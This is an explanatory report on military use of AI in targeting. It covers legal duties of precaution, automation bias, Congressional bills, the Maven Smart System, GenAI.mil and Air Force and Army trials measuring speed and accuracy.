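If a contract allows any lawful use, only the law limits that use, and in war this is chiefly the law of armed conflict. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that governments broadly agree that this law applies to weapons that use AI and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that existing rules on the responsibility of commanders, states and individuals still apply, though AI may make it harder to establish who was at fault.

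Besides distinction and proportionality, the law requires precaution. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places this duty on both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

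A commander does not have to watch the drone footage herself. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that proportionality should be judged by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. If the same standard governs reliance on a staff, a commander dealing with the rocket warehouse described earlier might divide the work as follows.

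| Step | When she can reasonably rely on others | When she has to look further |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying the warehouse** | Analysts have confirmed the software's label from a separate source | Another report contradicts the label, or nobody has tested the software on buildings of this kind |
| **Checking for protected places** | The staff have compared the site with a current no-strike list | She knows that the list is old, or recent film shows patients entering the building |
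| **Estimating civilian harm** | A qualified specialist has made the estimate | The estimate omits something she knows, such as families sheltering next door |
| **Weighing harm against military advantage** | Lawyers and planners can advise her | Always, because this judgement belongs to the person who decides on the attack |
| **Watching for changes before the strike** | Crews and analysts can watch the site and report | A report suggests that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive |

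Under this scheme, software is one more source of analysis, but it is harder to question than a human analyst. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, published on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that people cannot properly understand how such systems reach their decisions. Relying on them can still be reasonable, since people sensibly trust many instruments they cannot explain. But a commander has to base her trust on how the software performed in tests, and those tests may not reveal an error in the case in front of her.

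How much checking is "feasible" also depends partly on how long the target will stay in place. A staff that receives 500 proposals in a day might argue that it can verify each one only briefly, and that may be true for a rocket launcher about to drive away. But the staff has a week to check a warehouse that will still be there next week, however quickly the software found it. A commander who blames a brief check of the warehouse on lack of time has a much weaker defence, because the headquarters set that schedule itself.

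Responsibility for an operator's excessive reliance on AI can extend to whoever wrote the procedure the operator followed. Kahn and colleagues generally treat such reliance as human error rather than a software fault. Citing the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo, they make an exception for standing procedures that tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. An operator who follows such a procedure is following orders, so an inquiry that examined only the operator would miss the most important decision, which was to issue the procedure.

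### International texts that name automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is not legally binding. It urges states to train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated systems. The declaration's wording covers commanders as well as operators, and advisory software as well as weapons.

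A UN group of governmental experts is drafting the other text, on lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 version, which Kahn and colleagues quote, directs states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detection requires more than training, because a force would have to measure how often its people accept wrong advice. The words "as much as possible" let each state decide how hard to try. A rule about autonomous weapons also may not apply to software that only advises.

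The group was still discussing a draft in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the meeting, welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations as a valuable framework. Marijan expected states to decide within months how to continue these talks. The UN also held informal exchanges on military AI in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, describes armed forces using AI to help decide whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh civilian harm. Software that only gives advice can influence all three decisions.

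### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the human-judgement requirement and the review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change them by itself. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central file of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but the committee did not adopt a proposal to ban its use in choosing nuclear targets.

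The Senate bill gives an important testing role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would be included in the final law.

Just Security compared six Senate bills from May and June, parts of which went into the committee's text. Nearly all rely on human control as a safeguard, but none fully defines it or states how much time and information a reviewer needs. An officer who must clear 300 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. A rule that requires only a person's approval would not distinguish those decisions from 300 made over a month.

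Some of the bills are more demanding. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require additional human review of uncertain or unusual outputs. That could catch cases in which the software reports low confidence, but not those in which it reports high confidence but is wrong. Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with the law, and testers to examine how people and software work together in places with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that an AI system used in applying force makes no more errors than trained people.

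Slotkin's standard is easy to measure, but it compares the software with people when the decision comes from both together. Since people may check accurate software less, the combined error rate could be higher than a test of the software alone would suggest. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly criticises current model tests for revealing little about how people use AI under stress, short of time and within a hierarchy. One relevant proposal in the committee's bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills of its personnel, who need those skills to notice wrong answers.

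### Approval without scrutiny

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), published by Chatham House, a London research institute. His statement concerns formal authority, and it can be true even if nobody looks closely at the software's proposals. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral, a Chatham House researcher, told a newspaper that approval could become a "mere formality". Her warning is not evidence that this has happened.

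Witnesses raised the same concern with members of Congress on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice from the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The notice lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and rights groups, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so that hearing could set out the critics' case but could not establish how officers approve targets in practice. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

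Marijan argues that by the time a commander authorises a strike, the design of the software, its data and the expected pace may already have influenced her judgement. Only detailed logs of each approval could show whether that happened, and existing records may be far less detailed. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The Senate committee's proposed records would help answer that question and show how the software chose a target, but not whether the officer who approved it had read the file.

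## Who now does the analysis: records of systems in use

Detailed logs of approvals are rare, but officials, serving officers and Palantir have described how people use the software day to day. Their accounts show who can now access military data and which tasks the software performs. Most of these sources have a reason to promote the systems, and few give any measurement of how good the resulting analysis is.

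### The Maven Smart System, from data feed to order

Users of the Maven Smart System work through a map interface. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

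Suppose the rocket warehouse from the earlier example appears on this map. Computer vision finds the lorries in the drone film and draws a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. A user can then select a detected object as a target. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. She orders the strike in the same window and watches the result through the same feeds. If she chooses artillery, Maven sends the target details and firing order directly to the Army's artillery control system once a person has approved them, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

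Before Maven, staff did these steps in separate programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in March 2026 that people moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems". By September he was saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The figure is clearly rough. Joining the systems prevents errors in retyping coordinates, but it also removes a step at which people occasionally notice that a coordinate is wrong.

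How much of the analysis people still do depends largely on how carefully they validate the labels. CSIS calls validation quick and straightforward and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates. The volume of detections makes full validation unlikely. In a May 2025 speech, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, spoke of "millions of detects" a day (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Checking one million at five seconds each would take about 174 eight-hour shifts. Analysts therefore probably check only a selection, and the person or software that chooses it does part of the analysis.

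### What language models add

Computer vision can show where a lorry is. With a language model, an analyst could ask in plain words which warehouses received more lorries this week than last. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

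Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes three tools. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides AI assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build, test and release functions that run on a language model. A supply officer might use it to do a programmer's work, making a function that reads every unit's daily report and flags any artillery battery with less than two days' shells. If one battery reports its stock in an unusual format, the function may miss a shortage there, and she will see no flag and assume the battery has enough shells.

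Little public evidence supports the claims made for these tools. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS does not report which tasks those figures cover or how long the tasks took before. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, used an invented scenario and showed features that the company was still planning.

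The model behind the tools may also change. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions before the Pentagon's break with the company, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of these would become available in Maven. An analyst who has learned from experience where one model tends to go wrong would have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement.

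### How far Maven has spread

Two programmes share the name Maven. The Maven Smart System is the platform for combining and sharing data, while NGA Maven is the AI that analyses images and video. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* explains the difference, which matters because some user counts mix the two.

Whitworth gave the most widely quoted count, 20,000 active users, for NGA Maven, which people access through more than 35 tools. CSIS treated this as the number of Maven Smart System users. It then applied Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months and inferred roughly 80,000 users in 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) has since reported direct figures from James Mazol, a Pentagon official.

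| Date | Users | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | 20,000 | Agency director, counting users of NGA Maven |
| **January 2026** | About 50,000 | Pentagon official |
| **2026** | About 80,000 | CSIS inference, which relies on the supplier's growth rate |
| **September 2026** | Over 100,000 | Pentagon official |

Mazol's figures imply that the number of users doubled in about eight months. At the rate Palantir claimed, it would have reached about 126,000 by September, so growth has been a little slower, unless "over 100,000" was a cautious figure. Mazol linked the rise to the war with Iran, which began after the January count.

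The number of users will probably keep growing. From 1 October the Marine Corps allowed authorised personnel at every level of its main commands their own accounts, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard also plans to adopt the system (Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). But these totals count an analyst who works in Maven all day the same as an officer who opens it once a month, so they show how many people have access but little about who does the analysis.

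It has become harder to find out who is in charge of Maven. In November the Pentagon declined to confirm the name of the programme director, after renaming the responsible office the Super Intelligence Office and removing most of its leaders from the public website (Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Outsiders cannot currently name the official who answers for Maven's thresholds, and organisation theory suggests that the people who set a system's thresholds hold some of the real authority over what it recommends.

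### An eight-hour course

In March 2026 the Army was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said Maven was reaching units so fast that the Army had to start teaching it as soon as it could (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). The Army was also preparing a course for people who want to build their own tools with little or no code. Its staff college intends to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-ranking officers so that they know the system before they return to their units.

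The eight-hour course may be long enough to teach someone to open feeds, filter a map and pass on a request, but it is not long enough to teach them to interpret radar images. This hardly matters where a trained analyst has already validated the labels on the map, but the course would be far too short if its graduates began validating labels themselves. It is also much shorter than the certification that the Air Force requires of its targeting specialists.

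### Marines and the foreign press

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a crisis-response force, spent much of 2024 in the Pacific, where it used generative AI. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* cites two of the unit's officers, who spoke to reporters in February 2025. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said the unit had used a language model on both classified and unclassified systems to summarise situation reports. Captain Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, described a tool from Vannevar Labs that found and summarised mentions of the unit in foreign media. The commanders received these media summaries "probably biweekly".

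Neither officer held an intelligence analyst's post. Following the press of several countries would normally require people who read the languages, or a request to an intelligence centre, where it would join a queue. A unit at sea might have gone without the analysis. The tool may therefore have produced analysis that nobody would otherwise have done, rather than replaced an analyst.

In DefenseScoop's account, neither officer explained who compared the summaries with the original articles or gave figures for the time saved, the share of summaries with mistakes, or the number of decisions that changed as a result. Omissions would have been the hardest mistakes to notice, because a commander who reads only the summary can't tell that an article is missing. The unit could have measured omissions with little effort by asking a linguist to read one week's coverage and list what the tool had left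 out. Mistakes in the situation reports would have mattered more, since a summary that leaves out one line about fuel could mislead a commander about what a company can do.

The unit's former commander, Colonel Sean Dynan, called its use of AI "the tip of the iceberg". General Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, said he had no concerns about bringing generative AI into the force, apart from the security of communications links, because young Marines are "digital natives". Familiarity with digital technology is poor evidence that someone will notice when a fluent summary describes an article that does not exist.

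### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a general-purpose service, GenAI.mil, to its military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. It is mainly a tool for office work on unclassified networks, but Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

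Officials disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop (2026)). In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the service and that about half a million used it almost daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham (2026)) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer gave that figure the same week. A weekly figure cannot exceed the total to date, so either at least one of these statements is wrong or the officials were counting different things. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful for judging changes in work, because it separates habitual users from people who tried the service once.

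Users have also built their own agents, small assistants set up to carry out a recurring task. Earlier in the year, a senior official put their number at 100,000. By late June the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, was referring to hundreds of thousands. It also claimed that the service had cut many tasks "from months to days", but did not identify the tasks. The department has moved its search engine for policy documents onto the service, so a clerk can ask a language model about regulations directly.

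Access alone has apparently not been enough. The Pentagon set up a task force, led by two captains, to place technical experts in operational units and help the units use the service routinely. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) lists the 82nd Airborne Division among the first to receive this help. Non-specialists with an AI assistant may still need a specialist nearby, but a technical expert rather than the analyst they once relied on.

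### Intelligence products made without people

The NGA has gone further than summaries and by June 2025 was circulating some intelligence products that no person had worked on, each labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label also shows which part the machine did, such as interpreting the image or sending out the result. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so they could "possibly ask additional questions".

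This kind of label addresses one cause of over-reliance, which is not knowing that a machine did the work, but it does not show whether the work is right. If most products come to carry the label, readers may stop noticing it, and a general who wants to ask more questions will find no analyst who studied the image. The agency would not release the full text of its labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include an error rate.

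Specialists still do other kinds of work at the agency, but much faster than before. Whitworth said that a team in St Louis had used automation to produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in under eight weeks, which would have taken seven and a half years by the old process. He also gave a rare figure on quality, saying that the office that handles safety warnings for ships now makes 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors. These are the agency's own figures, for work that has fairly clear right answers.

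By May 2025 the agency had accredited its first two AI models against common standards for safety and reliability. Accreditation takes place before a model goes into general use, so it does little for models that troops make themselves. Another of the agency's projects encourages troops to do this. A kit called GAMBLER lets a unit in the field train its own detection model in hours or days instead of months, and sends the results to hand-held devices used by everyone from the brigade commander to members of a platoon.

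### Ukraine's Delta and other systems

American systems are the best documented, but other armed forces are developing or using similar ones. Ukraine's Delta is a digital map of the battlefield that combines reports from drones, sensors and troops. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and with Chinese experiments. They write that the systems differ substantially but all use software and AI to gather and sort intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. A drone crew can add a sighting to a shared map such as Delta for other units to use at once, so people whose main job is to fly the drone do some of the first sorting of information.

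Some NATO allies use the Maven Smart System. Stanley said that allies often share American aims but lack the resources, experience and scale. Buying a finished system solves part of that problem, though an ally may then depend on labels and thresholds that an American office and its contractor chose. The benefits also depend on connected data, in Europe as in the United States. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London research institute RUSI, links better finding and ranking of targets to a digitally integrated force.

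### Data in slides and spreadsheets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at two jobs that software like Maven might take over: supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning a day's air attacks. They concluded that writing the software would be easier than gathering the necessary data, much of which individual units keep in slides, local spreadsheets, notebooks and people's memories.

To supply ammunition, planners first forecast how much the guns will need. Maven can already help with this because it holds the list of targets. Planners then check what each unit has left, using reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. To place an order, they need to know what the depots hold and which supply units are available. To deliver it, they need a current map of usable roads and the dangers along them. Maven would have to take in most of this information before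 it could draft a supply plan.

Air planning has the same problem on a larger scale. It follows a 72-hour cycle, and in recent years planners have drawn up most of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. Secrecy rules and poor connections force different headquarters to keep their own versions of what is meant to be one master copy, and those versions stop matching. If a new report moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner who has yesterday's file may still send an aircraft to bomb it.

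In one of the study's examples, a small gap in the data stops the whole process. A target requires four missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable jets, each able to carry two of the missiles. But it has no access to the pilots' qualifications, which the squadron records itself, so someone has to phone and ask.

The units that hold such records worry that others might misread the data, use it without knowing its limits, or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but argue that the units should help design how the software uses their data instead of withholding it. A defence review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 again ordered every part of the Pentagon to open up its data. Between the two, the armed forces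 learned to share intelligence and the positions of their own units in near real time, but made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, lorries and pilots' qualifications.

Maven may therefore show the enemy's lorries more completely than the Army's own. Stanley conceded in September that the Pentagon was very good at "tactical use cases" but not at understanding its whole data architecture, including supply. A general who asks the system what he can strike tomorrow could get an answer that is right about the targets but wrong about the available aircraft, whereas an experienced staff officer would know which squadron to call to check.

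The study's estimates of what better data would achieve are less certain than its description of the obstacle. By analogy with parcel companies' scheduling systems, it estimates that software would cut the time needed to allocate aircraft to missions from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours. The study acknowledges that parcel companies do not operate under fire, and the system it proposes does not exist yet. It also warns that a faster process seldom improves operations much unless the armed forces change who decides, who validates and who oversees the work.

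### Specialists, newcomers and commanders

AI could change who does the analysis in at least three ways. Specialists could get through more work, people without their training could take over some of that work, or commanders could query the data without going through their staff.

The evidence is best for the first. Examples include the agency's maps and shipping warnings, and the much-quoted targeting team of 20 that matched the output of 2,000, though only in exercises. A Palantir application for the US Air Force is another example. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a company demonstration in which the application scanned unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. Its intended users are still targeting specialists, who could use it to search material they previously had no time to read.

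There is also good evidence that non-specialists now do some analysts' work, at least in searching, summarising and drafting. The Marine officers did so at sea, and many of GenAI.mil's half a million regular users probably do so in offices. The evidence that newcomers have taken over identifying targets is much weaker. The Army's short course and the Marine Corps' open accounts make this possible, but neither shows who validates labels in daily use.

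The evidence that commanders work without their staff is the thinnest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that several headquarters under three- and four-star generals now hold briefings directly from Maven instead of from slides. Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them in minutes, with detections already marked. In both cases, fewer people condense the material before the commander sees it, so the staff have less influence over what reaches him. But a staff officer may still choose what appears on the screen at the briefing, and software has already selected what to mark in the images. Records of the questions that commanders type themselves would settle the matter, but no armed force appears to have published any.

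### Scarce skills and the training of analysts

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets or plan a mission in detail, and think this work still needs experienced people. Checking information may become the scarcest skill. Generations of officers learned to double-check it, "sometimes painfully", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that users will assume the software has already done so. The software's confidence scores offer limited help, since an image classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

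The NGA values experience for another reason. Some of its staff have served for more than 40 years, and Whitworth wanted them to act as "coaches and mentors" to the models, correcting and refining what the models look for. Novelly (2026), in *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*, reported in June 2026 that the agency was making AI and data management part of its core job expectations. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said that both new recruits and existing employees will need training in these skills (Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*).

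These two policies could come into conflict over time. Veterans can correct a model because they have looked at enormous numbers of images. Beginners learn what an ordinary car park looks like, and start to notice an odd one, by counting vehicles, a routine task that software now does first. An analyst who joins today may spend her early years confirming the software's yellow boxes. She might learn the same lessons faster, since she will see many more images, or she might mainly learn to accept the software's labels. The agency could find out by giving each year's recruits the same set of unlabelled images after two years in the job and comparing their scores with those of analysts who trained before the software arrived.

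## What exercises and trials measured

In an exercise or trial, an armed force can set the problem, time the answer and compare people working with and without software. The most quoted result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020 and used to develop the Maven Smart System.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The original account is Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), another study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying them, removing the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises build up from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent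 targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

The numbers of people are clear, but Probasco does not say whether the cells matched in targets per hour, time from image to strike or the share of targets identified correctly, and she gives no source for the match. She was studying how the Army built the system and considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. She relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one development exercise. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* later reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload", a more specific claim than any in her study. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity and says the system has improved a great deal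 since, but gives no newer figure.

The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of work. The 2,000 could include people who supplied the cell with intelligence, whereas the 20 are only those in the cell itself. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The count of 20 probably excludes those engineers and the people elsewhere who collected the satellite images and trained the models. Some of the analysis may have moved to contractors and other agencies instead of disappearing.

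The comparison between the 2003 cell and the exercise cell that used Maven is fair evidence that a small team with modern software and data can run a fast targeting process in an exercise. It can't show how many people the software replaces, because the cells worked 20 years apart, and satellites, networks and weapons improved in between. The 2003 cell also faced an enemy who hid and fought back, while the exercise cell looked for targets its own side had set out. A controlled comparison would give the same targets to two similar teams, one with Maven and one without.

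Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave a clearer measure, the time taken to pass a target to another service. In the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in a commercial satellite image, and the system took 743 minutes to pass the target to a Marine missile unit. By 2024 the handover took less than one minute. The gain is large and militarily useful, but it is in how quickly data travels between two services. The organisers already knew where the tank was, so the time is little guide to the quality of the analysis.

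Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, with 72 seconds for each one. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds, and a single commander approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer describing how they agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." We can tell from this remark that an officer can work this way, but not how common the habit is or whether the officer was wrong to accept.

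Probasco also found that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and had its developers improve it, and that operators sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This is close to calibrated reliance, but it was easier to achieve in an exercise, where users had time to check the results and engineers were at hand.

The Scarlet Dragon exercises also changed who could do the analysis. Maven lets the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air support search satellite images themselves; without it, they have no easy access to satellite data. The emphasis of the exercises has since changed. According to the Department of War, the December 2025 round tested drones and defences against them, and used Maven to share targeting data.

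### How often the software recognises an object

Early figures on Maven's accuracy seem to contradict one another. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that Maven's first algorithm for drone video could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in Somalia, where it deployed algorithms around the end of 2017.

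Both could be true, because "accuracy" can mean how many of the vehicles the software finds or how many of its detections are correct. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks, sheds and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its marks are wrong. The first figure matters most to an analyst who fears missing a vehicle, and the second to one who has to check the marks.

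The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that American forces were already using the system by then to find targets in the Red Sea and elsewhere. Developers have since replaced the models, so the figures are out of date, but no newer public comparison of this kind seems to exist.

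These figures are still useful for working out how people should use an imperfect detector. Suppose they are the shares of 100 tanks that the software and the analyst would each find, and that the two miss tanks independently. An analyst who studies every image herself and then checks the software's boxes will find about 94 tanks, more than either would alone. An analyst who looks only inside the boxes will find at most the 60 that the software found. The same software can therefore improve the analysis or make it worse, depending on whether anyone still looks outside the boxes.

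*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This weakens the claim that the early system saved lives there. It does not prove that Maven caused the rise in deaths, since the United States has changed its rules for approving strikes in Somalia more than once.

### Three trials in Las Vegas

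The US Air Force has published more numbers than the Army. In 2025 it held three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasted about two weeks, during which software teams wrote tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. Each trial covered a different part of the managers' work.

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
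|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon to a known target | Build courses of action |
| **Software teams** | Five | Seven | Seven |
| **Operators** | American and Canadian | American | American, British and Canadian |
| **Speed** | Team decisions seven times faster | Software under 10 seconds; people about 16 minutes | Software under a minute; people about 19 minutes |
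| **Quality** | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to people's | Error rate similar to people's | Best tool's plans 97% viable; people's 48% |

In DASH 1, the problem might be an enemy unit to strike, a crew to rescue or a friendly force to resupply. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). This design is better than Scarlet Dragon's because the same kind of people faced the same kind of problem twice. But they did the unaided run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. The Air Force wants the tools to act as a staff officer who drafts plans and reports, not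 as a commander, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

The largest numbers came from DASH 2, where two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The software produced 30 times more options than people working alone (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, gave a smaller example in which the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes. That is 400 times as many plans per minute (Breaking Defense, 2025, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*).

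Claude added that not all of the plans would work. He told The War Zone, for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that in one kind of mistake the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such an error is hard to catch because the aircraft is available, the weapon can destroy the target and the timing works. A checker has to know how the sensor behaves in bad weather and think to ask about it.

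His warning is compatible with the finding that the software made errors about as often as people did, because a tool with the same error rate that produces many more plans will produce many more bad ones. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. At those rates, about 90 of 300 options for one problem would be flawed before the correction and fewer than 30 after it. A person would normally see only the top of the list, so whether they saw the flawed options would depend on how low the software ranked them.

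In DASH 3, operators and software had to combine many actions into a plan. For example, a bomber might approach by several routes, each with different refuelling, intelligence and protection. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. The 97 and 48 per cent figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, and Henley reports them in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved. None of her accounts of the 2025 trials gives the number of plans behind a percentage or explains how the judges decided that a plan was viable.

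### Why the best tool did so well

Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers gave operators an hour to solve problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the trial was unclassified, the operators worked with approximate data instead of the networks and figures they knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered some of it.

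The winning company had also prepared that material, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent score therefore reflects both the software and its developers' preparation. A headquarters with mismatched spreadsheets should not expect the same score. The human score depends just as much on the setting, and the same operators might do much better on an ordinary air strike.

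Publishing only the best result from seven teams also makes the software look slightly better than it is. Suppose each of the seven tools produced sound plans 85 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest score would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. Picking the best result cannot explain a gap as wide as 97 against 48 per cent, but a buyer would still want to know the other six scores and how the best human team did.

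DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that company staff often sat beside the battle managers during DASH 2's 45-minute simulations and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it also means that the Air Force judged the software with the same users and type of scenario it had been fitted to. A squadron that received it a year later would not have a tool fitted to its own users and scenarios.

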